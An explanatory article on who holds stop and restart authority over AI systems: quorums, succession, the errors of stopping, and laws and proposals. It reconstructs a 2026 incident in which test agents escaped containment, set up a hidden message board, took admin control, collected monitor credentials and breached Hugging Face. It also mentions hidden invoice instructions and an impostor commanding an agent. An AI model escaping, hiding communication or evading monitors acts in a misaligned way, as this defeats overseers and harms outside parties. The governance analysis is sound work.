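# Approval quorums and succession of decision-makers for AI incident response

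## What approval quorums and orders of succession are

An approval quorum is a rule that at least k of the n people an organisation has named in advance must agree to an action. An order of succession is a ranked list of the people who take over a role when its holder is unavailable. Organisations that build or use AI systems need both. Someone must have the right to stop a misbehaving system, someone must later decide whether it may run again, and an incident can start while the people who would normally decide are asleep or out of reach.

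In an invented example, a company pays its suppliers through an AI agent, a program that lets an AI model plan and carry out tasks with little supervision. At 2:10 a.m., an alert shows that the agent has changed the bank details of eleven suppliers and is sending money to the new accounts. The on-call responder (the person on duty who receives alerts and acts on them first) checks the company's policy, which lets only the chief technology officer stop the agent. She is two hours into an eleven-hour flight. The head of security wants to stop the agent now, but the head of finance wants to leave it running because it also pays wages at 6:00. The head of product claims that the technology officer put him in charge while she is away, but nobody can find a written record of this, and the payments continue.

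The responder knows how to cut the agent off, but he has no stop authority, which is the right to order the pause, isolation or shutdown of an AI system, agent or training run. Restart authority is the right to approve resuming a stopped system, in whole or in part. The policy does not mention restart authority, so if somebody stops the agent, there will be a second argument about the wages before six.

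The company in effect has a quorum of one out of one. If the policy had allowed any one of the technology officer, the head of security and the head of finance to act (1-of-3), the head of security could have stopped the agent alone. Under a 2-of-3 rule, she would have needed a colleague's approval, and with the technology officer on a flight, only the head of finance, who disagrees, could have given it. One person's absence turns a 2-of-3 rule into a 2-of-2 rule without anyone deciding to change it.

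An order of succession lists who takes over when a decision-maker is unavailable. If the list runs from the technology officer to the head of security to the head of infrastructure, the responder knows whom to call next. A delegation of authority is a written statement of which powers a deputy receives, when they begin and when they end. The head of product cannot produce one. It might allow a deputy to stop the agent but not restart it, and end her powers when the plane lands. A place on the succession list also doesn't make someone the incident commander, the person who directs the whole response until a formal handover. Someone can run an investigation without having the authority to shut the agent down.

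Perez (2026) argues in *The Law of Stop* that the popular phrase "kill switch" makes stopping AI sound like an engineering job, when the hard part is institutional: what people can interrupt, who may do it, what evidence is enough, and whose knowledge counts. Quorums and succession mainly concern who may do it. Klaassen and Frazier (2026) complain in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that American lawmakers who want kill switches have left unclear who would use them and what exactly they would shut off.

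### From one blocked request to a withdrawn model

The scope of a stop matters because the word covers actions of very different severity. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) sorts the measures open to a developer into five groups: restrictions on particular users, limits on how often users may access the model, limits on its capabilities, limits on what users may do with it, and shutdown. Shutdown also varies in severity. A developer can take the model off the market, cut power to the machines that host it, forbid its return until an independent review approves, or irreversibly destroy it.

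Five actions along that range come up again and again in AI incidents:

| Stop | Main cost | What it takes to undo |
|---|---|---|
| Block one request or output | One user goes without one answer | Usually nothing; the next request goes through |
| Pause one agent | Its tasks wait, some of them half finished | A check of the unfinished work, then a resume command |
| Revoke an agent's credentials | The agent loses every service that those credentials opened | New credentials and fresh permissions |
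| Halt a training run | Idle computers and a later model | A restart from the last saved state |
| Withdraw a model from all customers | Every product built on it fails or falls back to something else | A fix, tests, and usually a return in stages |

Credentials, the passwords and digital keys that open accounts and services, matter because an agent may resist an instruction to stop. Perez distinguishes the model from the program that runs it. A model asked to send an email only produces a request, and the program that holds the account sends the email. A person can therefore halt the model's actions, whatever it produces, by revoking the credential, closing the account or cutting the connection. In IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, Brian Trzupek of the security company DigiCert similarly recommends giving each agent workload its own identity and revoking its access if necessary.

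Even a successful stop can leave problems to fix. If an agent has passed a payment instruction to another system, stopping the agent may not cancel the payment, as Gulf News' *AI's kill switch* points out. Halting further changes to customer records does not correct those already made, and the eleven suppliers' bank details stay wrong until somebody corrects them.

Two recent cases involved the more disruptive measures. After its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on new models for two weeks. The Stack's *OpenAI took a two-week break from training new models to improve safety* reports that the company spent the time hardening its research environments and widening its monitoring. Withdrawing a model from customers is harsher, because the people who lose access had no part in the decision. On 12 June 2026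 the US government ordered Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to bar foreign nationals from two of them, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Perez recounts that Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Full access returned on 1 July.

Withdrawing a model also tends to do more harm the longer it has been in use. O'Brien and colleagues note that Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay within 16 hours and Meta pulled its science model Galactica within three days, before other businesses had come to depend on either. They worry that companies will hesitate longer once a model is built into many other products, where a shutdown can break applications, send customers to competitors and, in some industries, cause deaths. Someone who may block a request on her own judgement should not automatically be able to withdraw a model.

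### The four errors

A missed stop is a failure to stop a system that should have been stopped. A false stop is a stop ordered on an alert that proves harmless. Once a system is down, the people in charge can also make the mistake of restarting it too early or keeping it down for longer than the danger warrants. O'Brien and colleagues say the aim for stops is that these measures "are executed when needed but otherwise do not happen". Each extra signature required on a stop order makes a false stop less likely but a missed stop more likely. Each extra signature required on a restart guards against haste but adds delay. An organisation can use a different k for each decision, and the errors rarely do equal harm.

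Perez tried to measure missed stops by having two language models from different laboratories independently code some 1,400 incidents from a public database of AI harms. No stop occurred in roughly 80 per cent of the 1,213 incidents he retained. Where a stop was possible but absent and the harm was informational, economic or societal, as with deepfakes or fraud, the missing element was mostly legal or institutional. Someone could have intervened, but nobody had clear authority to do so. For physical harms and for agents, the missing element was mostly the technical capacity to stop, which a list of designated decision-makers does not provide. The 80 per cent figure may overstate how rarely stops occur, since a stop that came early enough to prevent harm may never have entered a database of harms.

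A quorum of one does not prevent all missed stops either. Perez describes a man who fell at the foot of an escalator near Boston in February 2026, his shirt tightening around his throat. Anyone present had the right to press the marked stop button, but it was nobody's job to do so. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee stopped the escalator, and he died ten days later. An on-call responder does have that job, but can still misjudge an alert. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), on-call staff at OpenAI decided in June 2026 that an evaluation with suspicious agent activity did not need to stop.

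False stops seem minor to security teams but disruptive to everyone else. McEachran (2026) warns in *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* that a shutdown could disrupt daily operations around the world and that the organisations affected need a plan of their own. If an organisation stops its payment agent three times in a month for no good reason, staff will probably hesitate at the fourth alert and may then fail to stop the agent when they need to.

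Premature restart is the least visible of the four errors because the system looks healthy until it fails again. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, points out that lifting containment before removing the threat puts everyone back where they were before containment. Suppose the payment agent went wrong because somebody had hidden instructions in an invoice. If the head of finance restarts the agent at ten to six and the invoice is still in the queue, the agent will read it again.

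People often dispute whether a delay was needless, even afterwards. The US government justified the June order by citing a demonstrated way around the models' safeguards. Anthropic answered that the bypass was narrow and already known, that other public models had comparable capability, and that nobody had shown any harm. It restored full access only after training a classifier, a filter that screens requests, to block the bypass. The two accounts therefore differ on whether the nineteen days were the time a repair took or the result of a stop that was unwarranted from the start.

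### Choosing a substitute during the crisis

The company in the invented case could hold a quick vote on who stands in for the technology officer, but the agent would keep making payments in the meantime. The time available can be very short. Perez cites a news report that Anthropic had 90 minutes to take Fable 5 down in June, and Gruetzemacher expects some losses of control to unfold faster than people can make decisions.

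The winner of the vote would also have a weak claim to authority. The head of finance has no reason to accept a deputy whom the head of security proposed a minute ago, and an engineer who gets contradictory orders from two self-appointed deputies may well obey neither. The dispute can also arise between companies. IT Brew asks whether the vendor or the customer's chief information officer gets to press the button when the AI is part of software that a business has bought.

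O'Brien and colleagues expect customers, shareholders and possibly regulators to discourage developers from restricting their models, more strongly as dependence on the models grows. If an organisation picks its decision-maker during an incident, these groups can lobby for someone who is unlikely to restrict the model. Lobbying over the choice is much harder if the organisation named that person months earlier.

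An impostor also has the best chance of succeeding when a decision-maker is appointed on the spot. In one documented case Perez relates, an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges on the orders of a stranger who had only changed his display name to match the owner's. People may be harder to fool than an agent, but a tired responder in a chat channel at two in the morning also has little more than a display name to go on, unless someone settled beforehand who could give the order and how to verify it.

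Naming successors in advance seems clearly better than choosing a decision-maker during an incident. A group choosing during the incident can pick whoever understands the fault, while a list may be out of date or put someone unfamiliar with the system in charge. But the expert can advise without holding the authority, and the organisation can correct the list between incidents. Nobody here has timed the two methods against each other, so this judgement rests on how incidents tend to go.

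### How the idea entered writing on AI

Researchers wrote about how many people must agree before they wrote about what happens when a decision-maker is absent. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, considered a committee that oversees one powerful AI system and needs some way to override it. They suggested that a shutdown command should perhaps require the full consensus of the overseers (n-of-n) for some systems, and that any one overseer should perhaps be able to issue it alone (1-of-n) for others. They did not choose between the two rules.

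A simple example of shared control is a computer that runs only after several users have entered their passwords. The quorum required to run a system also determines how many people can stop it. If a system runs only while at least k of n people consent, any n − k + 1 of them can halt it by withholding consent. If all n must consent, any one person can halt it.

Critch and Krueger warned that overseers who can each halt a system may do it so often that the system becomes useless, especially when they disagree about whether it works properly. A malicious actor who gains access to the shutdown mechanism could also threaten everyone who depends on the system, so Critch and Krueger would give access only to secure and trustworthy institutions and keep it revocable. If a committee must deliberate first, a member who suspects that the system is misaligned, meaning that its goals conflict with those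 of its overseers, may hesitate to propose a shutdown. The others might vote the proposal down, and the system might learn of it and make the next attempt harder. Critch and Krueger wanted committees to be able to meet where the system could not observe them. Their discussion of override commands does not deal with an overseer who cannot be reached.

O'Brien, Ee and Williams briefly addressed that gap three years later. Their paper adapts incident response from cybersecurity to AI models that developers keep behind an interface they control. They ask developers to define explicitly who may decide to restrict or shut down a model. A footnote adds that the process should cover "chains of command in the case that top-level decision makers are unavailable". They left the division of authority itself out of scope.

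By 2026, writers had begun to ask whether one arrangement could serve every kind of incident. Gruetzemacher, writing about catastrophic losses of control, separates accidental incidents, in which systems interact too fast or depend on each other too tightly, from adversarial ones, in which an AI system works against the people trying to contain it. For accidents, he wants automatic circuit-breakers like those that halt stock trading in a crash. They would be set up beforehand, be quick to reset, and act without approval from a human quorum. For adversarial incidents, he wants deliberate escalation, in which each harsher step requires higher authority and stays in force until someone has verified that the threat is gone. The absence of a decision-maker does the most damage in adversarial incidents, and Gruetzemacher allows that the most extreme measures may need protocols that take effect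 when coordination with the people in charge is impossible.

The distinction helps with design, but it helps less during an incident at 2:10 a.m., because the responder has to act before knowing which kind of incident it is. A fault in the payment software and an agent covering its tracks can produce the same alert, and Gruetzemacher leaves detection and verification out of his framework.

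## The stop decisions in the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face and other outside services. OpenAI had several earlier chances to stop them. OpenAI's technical report of 26 August details when people stopped or resumed things, often to the minute, but is much vaguer about who gave the orders.

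The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. They ran on two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the research model did most of the damage. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. It also hosted a service called Artifactory, where agents could fetch software packages. Agents turned Artifactory into a message board and a route to the internet, so most of the stop decisions concerned that service or the tests that relied on it.

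| Date (2026) | What happened | Who decided, on OpenAI's account |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw disallowed internet access | OpenAI reports no decision |
| 27 June | An evaluation kept running after an alert | On-call response staff advised against a stop |
| 5 July | Artifactory went offline | "OpenAI", with no role given |
| 7 July | Cyber evaluations resumed | Not stated |
| 11–13 July | Agents breached Hugging Face | Nobody; OpenAI did not know |
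| 19–20 July | Test runs stopped and containment began | Incident responders; no approver given |

### The warnings of May and June

By 26 May, agents in training runs had reached the internet by a route OpenAI had not intended. Around the same time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and several instances of disallowed internet access. OpenAI doesn't say which team this was, whom it told, or whether anyone considered a pause. The team may have had no rule for what to do next, since OpenAI only later began to write down which behaviours require escalation.

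This early sighting may have mattered more than anything staff saw in June, because OpenAI was still training new models. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a post that accompanied the technical report, the company began training the research model and several others in May and June. The agents that rebuilt the message board in July had trained while the first board and the internet route were open. OpenAI later searched the records of one training run behind the research model and found that serious unauthorised communication, such as sharing data with other agents, had risen as training went on. Halting the training in May might have kept the model from learning this habit, which stopping an evaluation a month later could not undo.

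On Saturday 27 June, a security tool flagged a port sweep, a systematic search for open connections on a network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board and to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff then "advised that stopping the evaluation run was not required", in OpenAI's words. "Advised" leaves it unclear whether they had the authority to stop the run or were making a recommendation to someone who did.

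OpenAI gives no reason for the advice. ExploitGym asks agents to break into software, so a network scan may have looked like an agent doing its assignment. The responders also seem to have missed a more serious breach, in which agents had gained administrator access to Artifactory the evening before. OpenAI mentions evidence of this compromise only when it describes the investigation of 5 July. The agents used that access for another week.

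### The shutdown of 5 July and the restart of 7 July

Heavy agent traffic crashed Artifactory late on 4 July. While restoring the service the next day, responders noticed unusual activity and opened a security incident. They found an unauthorised user account and an added piece of software that let agents run commands, which showed that somebody had gained administrator-level control of the service. OpenAI took Artifactory offline and revoked the agents' credentials. A rebuilt version was running less than five and a half hours after the incident opened.

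The decision-makers had much better evidence than the on-call staff had on 27 June, but they still lacked important information. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for detection and response were unaware of the message board and of the significance of the agents' communication. The on-call responders had identified the board eight days earlier, and another team had seen it in May, but the information did not reach the leaders in a form they recognised. The rebuild erased the board only as a side effect.

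Casar (2026), a Texas congressman who has pressed OpenAI for records of the incident, wrote to the company that it let evaluations continue after both the June and the July alerts. This slightly overstates what happened in July. OpenAI says cyber evaluations "resumed" on 7 July, so there was some interruption, but it doesn't say when the interruption began. Somebody may have ordered a pause, or the tests may have been unable to run without Artifactory.

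OpenAI also does not say who approved the restart or what that person had to check. The fixes removed a shared credential and blocked the weakness responders had found. But agents reached the internet again just after midnight UTC on 8 July and had a new message board later that day. They then exploited a different, previously unknown weakness in the same service. The repair had closed one route but had not addressed the agents' tendency to look for others and share what they found. OpenAI's timeline also lists three failed attempts on 6 July to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service. The timeline does not identify who made them or show whether anyone noticed them before the evaluations resumed.

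This looks like a premature restart, and requiring a second signature would not necessarily have prevented it. Two security leaders who thought they were dealing with a software flaw would probably both have approved. The second approver would have needed to know about the message board to see a reason to refuse.

### Detection and containment

OpenAI made no stop decision while agents were inside Hugging Face's systems because it did not know they were there. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that the company learned of the breach about a week after it happened. Some 700 agents took part. OpenAI had software that checked models' chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out as it works) for signs of misconduct, but had not applied it to these evaluations.

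Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion on its own servers, as OpenAI acknowledged in its first disclosure. It could shut the agents out but could not stop them at the source. On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face announced the breach, OpenAI contacted it as an ordinary customer to ask whether OpenAI's data had been affected. The breach had begun on a Saturday, and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) lists among its repairs a change to alerting that pages a responder within minutes of a severe signal on any day of the week.

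OpenAI's own alert came at 12:03 UTC on Sunday 19 July, when a security tool detected unusual activity involving Artifactory accounts. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, took control of the machine running the service and created another administrator account. The secrets included credentials for the security tool's sensors. Responders did not at first know which activity to stop, because they had not yet linked the alert to ExploitGym. OpenAI does not say how much of the delay was due to investigation, or whether any was due to finding someone with the authority to act.

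On 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and blocked ExploitGym from running at all. They also found credentials that Hugging Face recognised from its own investigation, which connected the two incidents. OpenAI disclosed its involvement the next day. Its teams reported regularly to executives throughout the response, but the company doesn't say whether any step needed an executive's approval.

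The stop was still incomplete. By 23 July, OpenAI had shut down the workloads it knew of from the research model's family. On 25 July it ended all training and use of the research model and of models derived from it. On 29 July it shut down another saved version from the same family, which it had found only after the first sweep. In a letter of 10 August, the Office of Rep. Greg Casar (2026) asked when OpenAI had fully stopped the agent. That question has at least three defensible answers, depending on whether "the agent" means a test run, one model or every version of it. Anyone with the authority to stop a model also needs a list of where its copies are running.

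### New rules on roles and authority

OpenAI had an AI Safety Incident Response Plan before July. In the technical report, OpenAI promises to add a protocol for misalignment, with severity levels that determine when staff must escalate and a clearer list of the teams that must respond. The protocol also covers reports from employees, so they should have a way to report a sighting like the one in May.

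The change most relevant to authority is OpenAI's promise to clarify "decision rights", which cover pausing or terminating activity, isolating systems, containing damage, notifying affected parties and approving restoration. In its accompanying post, OpenAI promises clearer rules on "who can stop a run or approve restarting it". It doesn't assign these powers to a role, set a quorum or mention deputies in either text. OpenAI describes two oversight bodies, an internal Safety Advisory Group that makes recommendations to the company's leaders and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but gives no sign that either would order a stop during an incident.

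OpenAI had published a more concrete rule eight days earlier in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). When its monitoring system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot conclusively determine within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

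The rule contains two separate 30-minute periods. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system surfacing concerning activity. People then have another 30 minutes to judge the alert, which the post of 26 August counts from when they are paged. Even if the company meets both limits, the pause can come an hour after the system surfaces the activity. The agents may have been active for longer, since neither period starts when the behaviour does.

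On 18 August, the monitoring covered all evaluations and reinforcement learning that involved tools and models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, a more capable model then awaiting release, it covered every use with tools. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring used about 20 per cent as much computing power as running the monitored models. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company told reporters the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", though it said the incident had made them more urgent.

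The rule names teams but not the person who decides. The technical report gives paged responders "the option to end the relevant experiments", which suggests that any one of them may stop a run (1-of-n). But OpenAI doesn't say how many people must agree that an alert is false. Suppose a researcher dismisses an alert after twenty minutes and a security engineer disagrees. Their disagreement arguably shows that the matter isn't conclusive, so the run must pause. This reading seems sensible, and OpenAI would do well to write it down, because the researcher may have spent weeks preparing the run and be reluctant to pause it.

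If nobody answers the page, a default-to-stop rule pauses activity once a deadline passes without a decision to let it continue. OpenAI's August rule follows this logic, but a person still has to carry out the pause. The company says it is working on infrastructure to end evaluations automatically if the people it pages do not respond within a short period.

That work serves what OpenAI, in its post of 26 August, calls an "end goal of having fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". Reuters' *OpenAI Building 'Automated Shutdown' Capabilities For AI Tools, Letter To Lawmakers Says* (2026) quotes the company's letter to Casar and his fellow Democrat Doris Matsui as saying that engineers are developing such capabilities. News accounts link the letter to 2 September, but Casar's reply of that day dates it 31 August. The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated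 shutdown capability* (2026) notes that the process still requires people.

Automatic shutdown would have removed most of the five and a half hours on 19 July if the monitor had detected the problem and the shutdown system had identified what to stop. OpenAI is building tools that can halt evaluations by type, agent or task, which would help with the targeting. The monitor is a harder problem because anything that stops it from detecting a problem can also prevent the shutdown. On 19 July, agents obtained credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security tool, although the company does not report that they used them to disable the tool. Casar also asks about reports that monitoring systems were disconnected during earlier tests, which he says no OpenAI document has confirmed or denied.

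### Would different rules have changed the decision of 27 June?

A deputy would probably have made no difference. On-call staff answered the alert, and nothing in OpenAI's account suggests they were waiting for someone they couldn't reach. Requiring a quorum to approve a stop would, if anything, have made a stop less likely.

A quorum for continuing is more promising. If continuing the run had required a second person's consent, someone else would have had to look at the evidence. This would have helped only if that person saw something the on-call staff did not. A colleague from the same rota, with the same alert and the same idea of what a hacking test looks like, would probably have reached the same conclusion, whereas someone from the team that had seen disallowed internet access in May might well have objected.

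On one reading, then, the missing element was information. The responders apparently did not know that agents had gained administrator access the previous evening, and may not have known about the events in May. If they had known about both, even a single responder under the old rules might have stopped the run. In support of this reading, OpenAI says that its current monitoring system, if it had been running, would have paged the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. The claim deserves some caution, because OpenAI had used hindsight in its investigation to make the monitor better at spotting these kinds of behaviour. The claim is also about the July breach, so it doesn't establish whether the system would have flagged the run of 27 June.

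The other reading is that the responders knew enough. They had established that agents were exchanging messages through a service meant for software packages and using it to move through the network, neither of which an agent needs to do for its assignment. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) quotes the security practitioner Jake Williams, who says the security team clearly knew that agents were exploiting Artifactory and calls the failure to add monitoring "nothing short of negligence". His criticism fits 5 July better than 27 June, because OpenAI had found the full compromise by 5 July. But IANS also advises organisations to define beforehand when unexpected agent behaviour becomes an incident, and to isolate the agent and investigate before restoring its access. It lists scanning among the behaviours that need such a threshold.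 With that rule in place, staff on 27 June would already have had a threshold for judging whether a port sweep was serious.

OpenAI's 30-minute rule would have pushed in the same direction, if it had applied. The responders to the 27 June alert confirmed that the port sweep had happened, but decided that it didn't justify a stop. Read literally, the August rule doesn't allow that, because staff may let a run continue only if they can show that the alert was false. In practice, a tired responder might stretch "false positive" to cover "real, but normal for this kind of test". The rule also applies only to the most severe alerts, and OpenAI hasn't said whether it would now put a port sweep in that class.

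A different default would therefore probably have changed the decision, though perhaps not what followed. On 5 July, OpenAI took the affected service down, with far better evidence than it had on 27 June, and agents were back on the internet within three days. A pause on 27 June would have ended the agents' administrator access about a week earlier. To protect Hugging Face as well, the responders would have had to find out during the pause that the message board was part of a pattern going back to May, and keep the tests down until somebody had dealt with that pattern.

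OpenAI seems undecided about how much blame the early decisions deserve. The company writes in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but uses "should" instead of "could" in a post published the same day. Outsiders cannot determine which is right, because the public account of Saturday 27 June consists of a few sentences written by OpenAI. The company asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, for an independent review, but they concentrated on what the agents did. Forlini reports that the review covered only 7 to 13 July, while Casar gives its starting date as 26 June. According to The Decoder, METR has since argued that thorough independent investigations require the ability to interview staff. The on-call responders could explain what information they had that day and whether they believed they had the authority to stop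 the run.

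## What laws and developers' policies say about who decides

On 27 June, OpenAI's on-call staff had only the company's internal rules to follow. No American law gave anyone the authority to stop the test run. Perez surveyed forty instruments for governing AI, including statutes, technical standards and company policies, and found that only seven contained any binding stop requirement. Three of the seven, from the European Union, Korea and Vietnam, apply to a running system. The other four apply to a service or to someone's right to use it.

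Laws that address stopping an AI system mostly require that a stop be possible, and some also name an authority that may order one. They leave it almost entirely to organisations to decide who replaces an absent decision-maker.

### Laws and standards in force or on the books

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to a general duty. Under Article 14, the people who oversee a high-risk system (the Act's category for sensitive uses such as hiring) must be able to interrupt it through "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a safe state. The provider that supplies the system must build this in. The deployer that uses the system assigns the overseers and, under Article 26, must suspend use if the system appears dangerous. A hospital that bought a high-risk system would therefore have the authority to stop it, but would have to decide for itself whether one overseer may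 act alone and who covers the night shift. Perez points out that no public authority may use the stop button.

Paragraph 5 of Article 14 contains something close to an approval quorum. For certain systems that identify people by their faces or other bodily features, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although lawmakers may waive the rule for some police and border work. The rule lets a single doubtful reviewer prevent a harmful action. But if an organisation also required two people to approve a stop order, a harmful system could keep running because one of them had doubts.

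The European Commission has authority over general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, and Article 93 lets it require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall one. A provider that fails to comply risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. National authorities can order similar measures against a system that breaks the rules, but they may give the company up to fifteen working days to comply, a deadline better suited to a defective product than to an agent that is sending payments to the wrong accounts.

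Companies that sign the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models promise to allocate responsibility for managing a model's risks and to withdraw the model if they no longer judge those risks acceptable. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company meets the Code and California law, names legal entities as the responsible parties. OpenAI Ireland Limited is responsible for compliance in the EU, with oversight by its board of directors, and OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for it in California. This information is useful to a regulator who wants to impose a fine, but it doesn't give incident responders the name of a person, which they need when an alert comes in.

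Under Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, the head of any central government agency may require developers, providers and users to activate an emergency shutdown when people's lives or bodies are in imminent danger. Those who receive the order must comply unless they have good cause to refuse. This is a 1-of-n rule, meaning any one agency head can act alone, so the absence of one official matters little. Perez doubts that it could work in a real emergency because no dedicated institution supports the power. An agency head who has never dealt with the developer may not know whom to call, and two agencies could give contradictory orders.

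Under Vietnam's AI law, in force since March 2026, developers and providers must repair, suspend or recall a system after a serious incident and notify the authorities, who may also order a suspension or recall. Perez considers this the most complete assignment of responsibility for stopping a system in any national law he examined.

American AI law mostly requires companies to report incidents. According to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*, California's SB 53 requires developers of the most powerful models to publish safety frameworks, report certain critical incidents and protect whistleblowers. Reportable incidents can include a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, but neither SB 53 nor New York's similar RAISE Act gives anyone the authority to interrupt such a model.

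The AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary federal standard from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), deals with roles more directly. Its item MANAGE 2.4 calls for working mechanisms to supersede, disengage or deactivate a system that departs from its intended use. It also calls for organisations to assign responsibility for using those mechanisms and make sure people understand that responsibility. A company could meet this standard by assigning the responsibility to one person, without naming a deputy.

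### A government stop without a stop law

When the US government wanted to restrict access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, it had no law for halting AI models, so the Commerce Department used an export-control directive. Perez notes that the government never published the directive, stated its legal basis or disclosed a specific national-security finding. The president had signed an executive order on advanced AI a week earlier, but it does not specify who may halt a model. The directive also barred Anthropic's own foreign employees from accessing the models, which seems odd for a safety measure, since a company may need those employees to fix a fault.

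OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-5.6 that month, under protest, because the government asked it to. The government's leverage came from voluntary agreements.

Anthropic accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wanted a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". An on-call employee who has 90 minutes to withdraw a model must first establish that the order is genuine and what it covers. If a statute sets the procedure in advance, including whom the government will call and who at the company may accept the order, the company can rehearse it.

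### Proposals in Washington and Sacramento

Since July 2026, lawmakers, officials and companies have proposed ways to fill the gap. Two of the four proposals below come from Anthropic and OpenAI, which each wrote to California's governor, Gavin Newsom, in October.

| Proposal | Who would order the stop | When | What they could stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (US House) | The Secretary of Homeland Security | After a listed incident, such as a model sabotaging its own shutdown | One capability, user access or the whole model |
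| Anthropic's letter | A court, at the state attorney general's request | At an imminent risk of catastrophic harm | Release, internal use or further development |
| OpenAI's letter | The company that controls the operation | When a threat arises | A training run, an agent, its access to tools, or a service |
| California's recommendations | State officials | In an emergency, if the company refuses to act | A dangerous model |

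Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. According to an Anadolu Agency report that month, the bill covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing power to develop and earn at least $500 million a year. Their developers would have to remain able to refuse new requests, restrict users, reduce computing power, disable single capabilities and shut the model down completely.

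Under the bill, the Secretary of Homeland Security would decide after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. Neither would have to agree, so the bill sets a quorum of one. The triggers include damage, such as ten deaths or $100 million in losses, and behaviour, such as a model concealing its actions from monitors. The behaviour triggers would let the secretary act before anyone is hurt, but only if somebody notices the behaviour and tells the government, and the bill gives companies fifteen days to report an incident.

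An order would have to be proportionate, and the company would carry it out itself, because the bill gives officials no access to its servers. Defying an order could cost the company up to $20 million a day. The company could ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours and could later go to a federal appeals court in Washington, but the request to reconsider would not suspend the order. This allows a faster stop, at some risk that a mistaken one lasts a long time.

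The bill might not have helped in July, because its emergency provisions mostly cover behaviour outside controlled testing and OpenAI's agents started out in a test. A test that escapes its environment seems like the kind of case the bill should cover, and its drafters could easily say so.

Succession is a smaller problem for a cabinet office than for a company, because federal law provides for an acting secretary when the office-holder cannot serve. At the company that receives the order, the only person with the right credentials might be unavailable, for example on a long flight.

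The bill went to a House subcommittee and had not become law by early October. In September, a bipartisan group of senators debated a separate proposal for a power to block the release of unsafe models, which companies could challenge in federal court. Congress then left for its pre-election break. *Anthropic tells California governor courts should be able to block risky AI*, a Reuters report of 28 October carried by CNA, describes that proposal as stalled.

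California came closer to a shutdown law in 2024. SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed that September, would have required developers to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown" of a model, its training and any derivatives they controlled. They would also have had to state in advance the conditions for a shutdown and consider whether it could disrupt critical infrastructure. A narrower California bill, the PAUSE Act, which also failed, would have covered restarting as well. If a user of a companion chatbot showed credible signs of crisis twice within 72 hours, the chatbot would have had to stop responding until a human moderator had reviewed the case.

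Newsom issued executive order N-9-26 on 18 September 2026, giving two state agencies until 16 November to recommend whether the law should require independently tested kill switches, auditors inside AI laboratories and wider incident reporting. The order did not itself require companies to install anything, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*.

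Anthropic's letter of 15 October proposes that independent evaluators report serious risks to the attorney general, who could ask a court to suspend the model. All three would have to be convinced, so a mistaken stop seems unlikely, but so does a stop within the hour. The procedure suits a model that turns out to be too dangerous to release.

Anthropic relies on companies to act when an agent is already doing damage. It wants mechanisms like circuit breakers, which could cut off one agent or one customer, and the whole model only in extreme cases. Press accounts differ on whether it would accept a legal duty to build them. CNA reports that Anthropic opposes mandatory kill switches for entire models. Infobae's *Anthropic pidió a California que los tribunales puedan suspender modelos de IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic thinks every leading developer should be able to stop its models quickly,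 but fears that a law focused on this alone would give false reassurance. These positions are compatible, since a company can want every leading developer to have this ability without wanting a law to require it.

OpenAI would leave the decision with industry. *Anthropic и OpenAI предложили разные способы остановки опасных ИИ*, a Russian-language comparison of Anthropic's and OpenAI's submissions, reports that OpenAI's letter of 20 October supports a duty to build and use emergency mechanisms. The duty would fall on whoever controls the operation, whether developer, cloud provider or customer. OpenAI notes that a developer cannot always switch off independent copies of a model whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) are publicly available. According to Infobae, OpenAI did not propose letting a government block a model.

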